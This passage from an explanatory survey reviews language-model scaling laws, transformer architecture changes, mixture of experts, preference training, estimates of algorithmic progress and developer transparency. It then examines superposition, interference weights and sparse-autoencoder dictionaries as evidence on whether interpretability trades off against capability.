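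All three methods led to roughly the same advice, to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 3.2 times as large and train it on about 3.2 times as much text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended making it 5.5 times as large with only 1.8 times as much text, and most developers had followed them. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. It normally falls during training, and the earlier study lowered it on the same schedule for all its models. Losses measured partway through such a run are worse than those of a run planned to end there, which distorted the comparison between long and short training.

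Some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher may come from its better optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), slightly different tokeniser and different mix of the same data sources. Chinchilla was also the only large-scale test of the prediction, but a smaller experiment supports it too. When each was trained with 10²¹ operations, a model of 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, reached a lower loss than one of 4.74 billion, close to the size given by the older rule.

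Capability and size are therefore different variables, and the scaling claim is about capability. A more capable model can even have fewer neurons to interpret. Gopher and Chinchilla both have 80 layers, and each layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. The stream has 16,384 entries in Gopher and 8,192 in Chinchilla, so Gopher has about 5.2 million neurons and Chinchilla about 2.6 million. Someone labeling every neuron would have half as many to label in Chinchilla, the more capable model, although each one might be harder to describe. An experiment that compares small and large models without checking their loss or test scores might be measuring the effect of size alone.

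PaLM has nearly eight times as many parameters as Chinchilla and used over four times as much compute, but scored less than two points higher on MMLU. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of about PaLM's size should train on 11 trillion tokens, while PaLM trained on 780 billion.

Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it only minimises loss for a fixed training budget. Companies also pay to run a model each time someone uses it, and small models are cheaper to run. Developers have since trained small models on far more text than the rule recommends, so parameter counts have become an even poorer guide to capability.

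### Changes inside the layers

GPT-3, released in 2020, has almost the same architecture as GPT-2. Over the next three years, developers changed several parts of the transformer, usually to make training more stable, speed up the model, or lower the loss a little. Any effect on interpretability was a by-product.

Some of the changes concern normalisation, the regular rescaling of vectors whose numbers can grow or shrink as they pass through many layers. If x is the residual stream and f is an attention or feed-forward block, the original transformer of 2017 replaced x with Norm(x + f(x)), which rescales the stream after every block. GPT-2 and GPT-3 instead use x + f(Norm(x)), so the block receives a rescaled copy and the stream stays a running sum. Very deep models train more reliably with this arrangement because corrections travelling back from the output to the early layers can pass through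 the additions without a rescaling at every step.

Gopher also replaced LayerNorm, the usual form of normalisation, with a simpler one called RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 7) becomes (−1, 1). RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, which is 5 here, to give (0.2, 1.4). Both then multiply each entry by a learned number. RMSNorm needs less calculation, and models seem to learn about as well with it.

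PaLM and LLaMA changed the neurons. GPT-3's neurons follow the formula from the first section, n = g(x · a). PaLM and LLaMA use a gated version called SwiGLU:

n = s(x · a) × (x · c), where s(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here c is a second learned vector. The first factor gates the second: when x · a is strongly negative, s is close to zero and the neuron outputs almost nothing, whatever x · c is. Each neuron now needs three learned vectors instead of two, counting the one it adds to the stream, so designers usually cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the parameter count the same. Gated layers reached a slightly lower loss with the same compute, so developers adopted them. Noam Shazeer, the Google engineer who proposed SwiGLU, did not explain why it works.

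Transformers also need a way to represent word order, because the dot products in attention don't otherwise depend on it. GPT-3 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Gopher instead represents the distance between tokens, which let Rae and colleagues test it on longer texts than it was trained on. But this method took up more than 70% of the time the hardware spent on attention.

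Rotary position encoding, which PaLM and LLaMA use, captures the distance between tokens with little extra computation. It treats the entries of each query and key as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose the angle is 10 degrees per position. In the sentence about Mary and John, "Mary" is token 2 and the final "to" is token 14, so the key for "Mary" rotates by 20 degrees and the query for "to" by 140. Of these angles, only the difference, 120 degrees, affects the dot product. Putting 50 tokens in front of the sentence adds 500 degrees to both angles, so the difference stays the same. Different pairs rotate at different speeds, so some are sensitive to small distances and others to large ones.

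Another change reduces how much data a model must fetch from memory as it generates text. For every token, each attention head computes a value as well as a key. The value holds the information the head can copy from that token. A model that generates one token at a time stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and fetches them from memory for every new token. A model with Gopher's dimensions has 80 layers of 128 heads, and each key or value has 128 entries. It would store about 2.6 million numbers per token, or 5.4 billion for a text of 2,048 tokens. In PaLM, all the heads in a layer keep their own queries but share one set of keys and values. With the same sharing, the Gopher-sized model would store only 42 million numbers for the same text. Sharing can slightly reduce accuracy, so many later models give each small group of heads its own set.

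### Mixture of experts

All the models in the table whose design is public are dense, so every token uses every parameter. A *mixture of experts* is a transformer layer that sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. It lets a developer add parameters without adding much compute. Google's Switch Transformer of 2021 is the simplest well-known version, because it sends each token to just one expert. For a token with residual-stream vector x, its layer works as follows:

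1. A small learned matrix, the router, turns x into one score per expert, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
2. The layer picks the expert with the highest probability, p, and ignores the others.
3. The chosen expert processes x like an ordinary feed-forward layer.
4. The layer multiplies the result by p and adds it to the residual stream. Because p affects the output, training can adjust the router as well as the expert.

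If a layer has 64 experts with 100 million parameters each, it holds 6.4 billion parameters but uses 100 million of them for each token. The compute formula therefore has to count only the parameters in use.

Without correction, a router tends to favour a few experts. These get more training, improve, and attract still more tokens, while the others learn little. The Switch Transformer counters this with a penalty during training. For E experts, the penalty is proportional to E × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … ), where fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and an even split, the sum in brackets is 4 × (¼ × ¼) = ¼, so the penalty is 1 unit. If every token goes to one expert with near certainty, the penalty is about 4 units. Each expert also has a limit on how many tokens it accepts at once. Tokens over the limit skip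 the layer, so their residual stream is unchanged.

The router learns whatever division of tokens among the experts lowers the loss, and nothing in this procedure assigns an expert to a subject such as law or chemistry. The main practical drawback is memory, since the hardware must hold all the experts even though most are idle. Hoffmann and colleagues also cite evidence that the benefit shrinks for very large models, though they suspect the study behind it underestimated the benefit because it kept the amount of training text fixed. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek has since released models of this kind that compete with closed ones on standard benchmarks.

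### From continuing text to following instructions

GPT-3 learned only to continue text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might answer, or it might add more quiz questions, because web pages contain lists of them. Brown and colleagues addressed this by putting examples in the prompt, so that the most likely continuation was an answer in the same style. Developers later added training that made examples less necessary.

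Instruction tuning continues ordinary training on a new kind of text, instructions paired with good responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text it predicts is now the response. Rae and colleagues mention two early models, FLAN and T0, that were trained on instructions for many tasks and improved on tasks they had not been trained on.

Training on human preferences, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses comparisons between answers:

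1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and people choose the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the scores. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning.
3. The language model writes new answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started, since it might otherwise find odd answers that the reward model overrates.

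Preference training changes how a model behaves much more than what it knows. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice exam questions before and after preference training, and the two versions did about equally well on average. This suggests that most of the rise in MMLU scores came from the first stage of training, on ordinary text. In a blind comparison, raters preferred GPT-4's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts. The two models differed in other ways too, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

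### How much came from compute

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), most of them at the research group Epoch AI, tried to separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They then fitted a formula like Hoffmann and colleagues', except that the effective number of parameters and tokens also grows each year. A new method that reaches the same loss with half the compute counts as doubling the effective compute.

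By one estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, better methods improved performance about as much as multiplying compute by 22,000 would have, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. In a separate calculation, compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and methods for 5–40%. Compute here includes larger models and more data.

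These figures are uncertain. The 22,000-fold figure comes from extending a trend, and nobody has reached an old result with that much less compute. Researchers tended to introduce new methods and larger compute budgets at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The analysis also counts better data as a better method. Ho and colleagues measured only next-token prediction, so their figures leave out instruction tuning, preference training and all other improvements made after pretraining.

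*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether a single rate can describe progress, because it finds that the gain from better methods depends heavily on scale. With a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, tiny by modern standards, the total gain could be as small as 20-fold. At 2023 budgets the gain is far larger, and 72% of it comes from the move from LSTMs (an older design that reads text one token at a time) to transformers. Most of the rest comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' rebalancing of model size and training data. The percentage is measured on a logarithmic scale, so two successive tenfold gains count equally.

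Ho and colleagues attributed much less of the progress to the transformer. They estimated that it was equivalent to a 7-fold increase in compute, with a range from 3 to 46, or about a fifth of all progress in methods. Neither study clearly measured a large gain from the other changes to the transformer's layers.

If the 2025 analysis is right, normalisation, gating and similar changes together account for a small part of the progress, so a designer who gave up one of them to get a more readable model might lose little capability. Designers can also rebalance model size and training data with any architecture. But neither study tested readable designs, and some constraints meant to make a model readable change it much more than removing a gate does.

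### What developers stopped publishing

Brown and colleagues listed the number of layers, the width, the number of heads, the learning rate and the compute for eight sizes of GPT-3. Rae and colleagues even broke down the hardware time used to train Gopher. For GPT-4, OpenAI said only that it was a transformer-style model, trained on public and licensed data and then on human preferences. It gave "no further details about the architecture (including model size)", the hardware, the compute or the data, citing competition and safety.

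The same report shows that OpenAI understood quite precisely how capability depends on compute. Shortly after training began, its staff accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The published curve sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so readers can see how accurate the prediction was but not how much compute GPT-4 used.

*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* notes that OpenAI has not published parameter counts for GPT-4's successors, and that Anthropic publishes interpretability research but no architectural details of the models it sells. When Stanford University launched its Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023, Rishi Bommasani, who helped lead it, was already warning that companies were becoming less open (Stanford HAI, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023).

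The index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and compute), the model itself, and how people use it. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that it then fell to about 40. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use their models. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which makes scores like those in the table harder to trust for newer models.

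Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and scored some companies for the first time. They made several indicators stricter, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, though it remained one of the highest scorers.

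None of this makes a model harder to interpret. If OpenAI published GPT-4's size, the model's circuits would be no easier to read. The index also measures something different from access to a model's parameters. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba release the parameters of their main models, which researchers need to trace circuits, yet they averaged only 30 on the index because they disclose little else. Developers did become more secretive about more capable models after 2022, but they chose to do so, and their choice does not support the scaling claim.

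Secrecy does limit who can test that claim. Finding features and circuits requires a model's internal activations, so only OpenAI and anyone it gives access to can look for them in GPT-4. Other researchers have to work with open models.

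## Superposition, and why it may help capability

Superposition, the overlap between feature directions, may be a large part of why a model can be very hard to understand even when its parameters are public. If this overlap lowers the loss and also makes the model's internals harder to follow, then capability and interpretability conflict regardless of what developers publish or prioritise. This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect a trade-off.

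*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the simplest case, which has two features and a single number to store them in. Suppose the features are "this text is in French" and "this text mentions a dog", and each is present with probability p, independently of the other. The network could store only the first feature and always treat the second as absent, which gives an expected squared error of p. Or it could add 1 for French and subtract 1 for a dog, so that a positive total means French, a negative total means a dog, and zero means neither. This scheme fails only when both features are present, because they cancel out and the network misses both, so its expected squared error is 2p². If each feature appears in 1% of texts, sharing the number cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

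The rarer two features are, the more the network gains by storing them in one shared number. Recovering the features from that number requires a non-linear step, such as treating positive and negative totals differently. A linear rule can never account for more than half of the variation in either feature, however rare they are.

### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training finds such solutions by itself. They generated artificial data, so they knew exactly what the features were. Each input is a list x of n feature values. A value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

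h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction for feature i, and h is the sum of the directions of all active features, each multiplied by its value. To estimate feature i, the network takes the dot product of h with Wᵢ and adds a learned number bᵢ, the bias. ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. The loss is the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is (Iᵢ) and summed over features and inputs:

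L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, this loss behaves roughly like the sum of two terms:

L ≈ Σ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first term shrinks as the network gives more features a direction of full length. The second term penalizes *interference* between every pair of different features, which is the false signal that one feature produces in the reading of another. In a linear network, adding a feature beyond the first m never lowers the first term by more than it raises the second. The network therefore keeps the m most important features and drops the rest.

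The ReLU makes much of this interference harmless. When feature i alone is active at full strength, the network's false reading of feature j is ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ). If the two directions have a negative dot product, the ReLU sets the false reading to zero. If the dot product is 0.1, a bias of −0.1 cancels it. The bias lowers correct readings too, but the network can compensate by lengthening its vectors.

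Sparsity matters because this filtering works best when only one feature is active at a time. If five features are each independently active in 10% of inputs, two or more are active together in about 8% of inputs, but if each is active in 1%, the overlap falls to about 0.1%.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the others. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two, and the ReLU removes the negative overlaps.

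The change from separate to overlapping directions was sudden. With two features and one dimension, the best arrangement changed abruptly as sparsity and importance varied. Elhage and colleagues found this somewhat hopeful because a model may have no superposition at all under some conditions.

The m numbers in this network resemble the residual stream, where nothing makes features line up with single entries. To study neurons, the researchers trained a second kind of network to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so it could handle only 20 features. When features were always active, every neuron represented only one feature. When each feature was active in only 0.1% of inputs, every neuron was highly polysemantic. Networks can therefore compute with overlapping features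 as well as store them.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a model is in superposition. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the directions of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), an earlier paper by Lecomte and colleagues, *Incidental Polysemanticity*, argues that polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. In 2026 some researchers denied that superposition explains polysemantic neurons. The cause matters for the trade-off because removing accidental polysemanticity might not reduce capability.

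### How much random directions overlap

Real language models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles. The average overlap between two random directions follows from a short argument:

1. Take two random vectors u and v of length 1 in a space of m dimensions. Their overlap is u · v.
2. Rotate the axes until u points along the first one, so that u = (1, 0, …, 0). Rotation leaves the overlap unchanged, and u · v is now simply v₁, the first entry of v.
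3. Because v has length 1, the squares of its m entries add up to 1.
4. No axis is special, so each square has the same average, which must be 1/m.

The average squared overlap is therefore 1/m, and a typical overlap is about 1/√m. The table applies this to the residual streams of two models. The last row gives the typical size of the combined false signal from 50 other features, each active at strength 1 in a random direction. By comparison, a feature present at strength 1 would give a reading of 1.

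| | GPT-2 small | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Width (m) | 768 | 12,288 |
| Average squared overlap (1/m) | 0.0013 | 0.00008 |
| Typical overlap (1/√m) | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Typical departure from a right angle | 2.1° | 0.5° |
| Typical interference from 50 active features | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Training can produce directions that overlap less than random ones, but not much less on average. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on total overlap, which implies that d directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of at least (d − m) / (m(d − 1)). For 50,000 directions in 768 dimensions, this minimum is only 1.5% below the average for random directions.

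GPT-3 is 16 times as wide as GPT-2 small, so the average squared interference between two features is 16 times smaller. A model can also use the extra width to represent more features. GPT-3 would have the same total interference with 800 features active at once as GPT-2 small has with 50.

### Whether overlap lowers the loss

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used a similar toy network to study how loss depends on width. Its largest experiments had 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions. Features differed in how often they occurred, and on average one was active per input. An added training step controlled the amount of superposition by either shrinking the feature vectors towards zero or pushing them towards length 1.

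Shrinking produced weak superposition, in which the network represents roughly the m most frequent features and ignores the others. Its loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features, so the benefit of extra width depends on how common those features are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss should fall as 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width would cut the loss by only 13%.

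Pushing the vectors towards length 1 produced strong superposition, in which the network represents every feature and its loss comes mainly from interference. The squared overlaps shrink as 1/m, where m is the width, so doubling the width should halve the loss. Liu and colleagues fitted the loss to 1/m^a for three different patterns of feature frequency. The exponent a was 1.01 ± 0.05 when frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell in a straight line. The rule fails when a few features are far more common than the rest. At equal width, networks with stronger superposition also had lower loss, which bears most directly on the trade-off.

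The same toy network can also represent only some of its features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) gave it 10,000 equally frequent features, with about 50 active at a time, and varied the width. Narrow networks left many features out altogether, while wide ones represented them all. Every network represented more features than it had dimensions, but the loss fell as 1/m only above a critical width, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features.

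Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, GPT-2, OPT, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits. They found three signs of strong superposition:

- Every token had a vector well above zero length, although there were far more tokens than dimensions.
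- The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m, with a good deal of scatter.
- After allowing for a constant that differed by model family and test text, the loss fell with width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for the Chinchilla models imply 0.88 ± 0.06.

The first sign is nearly inevitable, because 50,000 vectors can't all be at right angles in a few thousand dimensions. The second shows that the overlaps are about as small as geometry allows, but it covers only the tokens in the final matrix. Features in the middle layers, such as the one for Arabic script that Bricken and colleagues found, might be arranged differently. Shi and colleagues conclude that these measurements don't identify what makes loss fall in the rest of the network.

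The exponent is also hard to interpret because larger models in these families are usually deeper as well as wider. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss due to limited depth probably falls at a similar rate, but they did not measure it separately. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits width and depth separately and finds that the Pythia models are consistent with a 1/m law. These models cover a narrow range of sizes, so the paper presents this evidence as less conclusive than its evidence on training time and adds support from other model families.

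*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that a transformer's parameter count grows roughly as its depth times the square of its width. A developer who doubles the width without adding parameters therefore has to remove about three-quarters of the layers. The model gains room for features but has fewer steps in which to process them.

### From overlapping directions to unreadable weights

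A model can still be readable when its features overlap. If only k of its d features are active at once, a procedure that finds the sparsest explanation of a vector can recover their values exactly from on the order of k × log(d/k) dimensions. This works only if the features' directions are suitably arranged and the person reading them knows what they are. In a trained model, nobody knows the directions in advance, so researchers must estimate them with tools such as sparse autoencoders.

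Even if we knew every feature perfectly, the connections between them would still be hard to interpret. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain why in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Suppose one component writes feature A into the residual stream along one direction, and a later component reads feature B along another. The strength of the direct connection from A to B is the dot product of the two directions, which they call a virtual weight. Almost all directions overlap a little, so almost every pair of features has a nonzero virtual weight, even unrelated ones. Virtual weights that are useless or harmful to the model's predictions are *interference weights*.

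In their first example, a network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and reproduces them. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, giving 100 useful weights, but the network has 10,000 virtual weights, and the rest are interference. When the researchers trained a second copy from a different random start, the useful weights were strongly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They then trained a more complicated network whose useful and interference weights had similar sizes, so discarding small weights would not separate the two kinds. They describe this work as preliminary, but they suspect that interference weights may be the main obstacle to understanding a model's circuits as a whole.

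In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 entries. They replaced its neurons with 4,096 more interpretable features, then multiplied out the matrices to get every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This gave 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of parameters.

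For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The model usually predicts well anyway because its other paths outweigh this one. The weight connects two ordinary tokens, so misidentified features can't explain it. Someone trying to understand the model by reading its largest weights would start with one that has no useful function.

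Some large weights are meaningful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights favour Chinese punctuation and the first bytes of Chinese characters, as one would expect. Turner and colleagues therefore measured how much each weight changes the model's output probabilities, and for a random sample of 7,765 weights they also measured how much the loss changes when the weight is removed. In total, the helpful weights in the sample lowered the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it. This fits the idea that having more useful connections helps a model more than the resulting interference hurts it.

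They then removed the weights that changed the output least. Removing 70% of all the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But 15% of 331 million is about 50 million weights, far too many to read. When they kept only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, performance got much worse.

Superposition therefore makes a model's computation harder to read, but it explains only part of the difficulty in this model. Removing all the interference would still leave tens of millions of useful weights. Turner and colleagues suspect that they described the model in the wrong units. The model may, for example, group tokens by language or part of speech, in which case a few connections between groups could replace thousands between individual tokens. Some of their features were also still polysemantic, and the attention heads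 probably were too. The experiment can't show how the problem changes with scale, since it covers one very small model whose loss was still falling when training stopped.

### What follows for the three claims

Superposition provides the best theoretical support for the claim that designing a model to be interpretable reduces its capability. If overlapping features lower the loss at a given width, forbidding overlap should make the model less capable. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy networks by penalising large activations, but this raised the loss. They expected the same method to have "a large performance cost" in a language model with a fixed number of neurons. Liu and colleagues use the same theory to suggest that encouraging superposition could let smaller models match larger ones.

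The design-cost claim, however, concerns a fixed training budget, not a fixed number of neurons. In an ordinary transformer, every extra neuron adds computation for every token. If a network spent computation only on active neurons, a designer could split a polysemantic neuron into several single-purpose ones with almost no extra computation. Elhage and colleagues' preliminary calculations suggested that superposition would no longer be the best solution in such a network. Mixture-of-experts layers partly meet this condition because they leave most of their neurons idle on each token. The theory therefore predicts that removing superposition would reduce capability in ordinary dense transformers, but it leaves open whether another architecture could avoid that loss.

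The theory doesn't settle the scaling claim. Any two features interfere less in a wider model, so each should be easier to read. But a more capable model probably represents more features, and ten times as many features means a hundred times as many possible connections. In Guo and colleagues' toy network, the number of represented features per dimension first rose with width, then fell once the network represented all 10,000 features. Language may have no such limit, because a larger model can keep learning rarer facts. Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would disappear, stay level or increase with scale.

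The coverage claim depends on how well researchers' tools find the overlapping directions, and the theory doesn't predict how well they will. But Elhage and colleagues warned that a large model might need a dictionary of features a thousand or more times the size of the layer it describes. Coverage could fall in larger models because a big enough dictionary takes too much compute to train, even if every feature would be easy to understand.

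## Extracting features and circuits from large models

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues warned that a large model might need an enormous dictionary of features. Nobody had built one for a large language model at the time, but in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to build dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Other researchers have traced circuits in models of different sizes. Most of the evidence on the coverage claim comes from these two lines of work.

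### How a sparse autoencoder works

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the formulas for the sparse autoencoder that Anthropic used. For a vector x of activations, such as the residual stream at one token, feature i has an activity fᵢ and a direction dᵢ, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions in proportion to their activities:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

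x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here eᵢ is a learned vector that detects the feature, cᵢ is a learned number that sets how strong the signal must be, and b is a learned vector that every reconstruction shares. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the autoencoder's own loss, averaged over many tokens:

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by halving every activity and doubling every dᵢ, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

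The number λ sets the balance between few active features and accurate reconstruction. If a single feature's direction has length 1 and a perfect reconstruction needs it to have activity r, then giving it activity f adds (r − f)² + λf to the loss. This is lowest at f = r − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a feature that should have an activity of 3 gets 2.5, and one that should have 0.4 gets zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features for a person to inspect, but it drops more of the weak ones and understates the rest by more.

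In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed the penalty on feature activity, so training no longer shrinks the features' values. Their autoencoder keeps the k most active features for each token and sets the others to zero, which lets the researcher choose the number of active features directly. With the same number of active features, it reconstructs GPT-2's activations more accurately than the older design.

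Sparsity still trades off against reconstruction, and an autoencoder can do well on both without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues note that an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active feature by holding a separate entry for each possible vector. At the other extreme, reconstruction becomes trivial once k, the number of active features, approaches the width of the residual stream.

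### Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens for the largest. Both teams called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

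| Language model | Features in the dictionary | Share dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

The dead features are mostly an engineering problem. Their share rose as the dictionary for a single language model grew, so the increase isn't evidence that the method works less well on larger models. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. The researchers fixed this by initializing each feature's detecting vector to point in its output direction, and by training dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed.

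Many of the live features are easy to recognise. One in the largest Claude dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues chose this example for its clarity, so it shows that a large commercial model has readable features but not how common they are.

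The dictionaries are also incomplete. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token of Claude's text, and together they left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

More features help, with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error E of a GPT-4 autoencoder with n features, k of them active, where E = 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation:

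E = e^(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + e^(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For k = 32 and n = 16 million, the first term is about 0.10 and the second about 0.20. The second term doesn't depend on n, so if the formula held at every size, even an unlimited dictionary with 32 active features would leave about a fifth of the variation unexplained. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, that a short sum of directions can't capture.

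Bigger dictionaries also take much more compute to train. The number of tokens needed to finish training a GPT-4 autoencoder grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. Compute per token grows about in proportion to n, so total compute grows roughly as n^1.65, and ten times as many features would take about 45 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues expect the token requirement to grow faster eventually, because otherwise each feature in a huge dictionary would be trained on almost no examples.

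Their most direct test of the coverage claim used a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup but differ in size. With 32 active features throughout, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error falls as 1/n^0.1 in a small model and 1/n^0.05 in a large one, where n is the number of features in the dictionary. Halving the error would then take about a thousand times as many features in the small model and about a million times as many in the large one.

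Holding k at 32 weakens this comparison, because a larger model may represent more things about each token, and the fixed k might then leave out more of them. A larger k might recover them, but a person would then have more features to read per token.

### Measuring the loss in training compute

A reconstruction error of 30% is hard to interpret, since the missing part might be noise or might be exactly what the model needs to do algebra. Researchers therefore run the same kind of replacement test as Bricken and colleagues, and usually report the share of loss recovered:

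1 − (loss with the reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with the activations set to zero − original loss)

The 16-million-feature dictionary scores 98.2%, but Gao and colleagues put that figure in a footnote because they consider it misleading. They preferred a comparison based on training compute. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 has the same loss that an ordinary model would reach with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

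The two figures come from the same experiment. They differ so much because setting the residual stream to zero partway through a model erases everything the earlier layers computed, which makes the loss so large that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

The table uses Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss to estimate the size of the effect. It starts from a model like Chinchilla and cuts its parameters and training tokens by equal factors. It assumes that setting the activations to zero gives a loss of 13, a value that a participant in an online discussion of the measure thought plausible. Each row gives the score a reconstruction would get if it raised the full model's loss to that of the smaller model.

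| Share of training compute | Predicted loss | "Loss recovered" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.94 | 100% |
| 10% | 2.04 | 99.1% |
| 1% | 2.18 | 97.8% |
| 0.1% | 2.39 | 95.9% |

A score of nearly 96% could therefore mean losing the benefit of 99.9% of the training compute. In a strong model, the last few hundredths of improvement in loss take the most compute to achieve, and they probably contain much of what distinguishes it from a weaker one.

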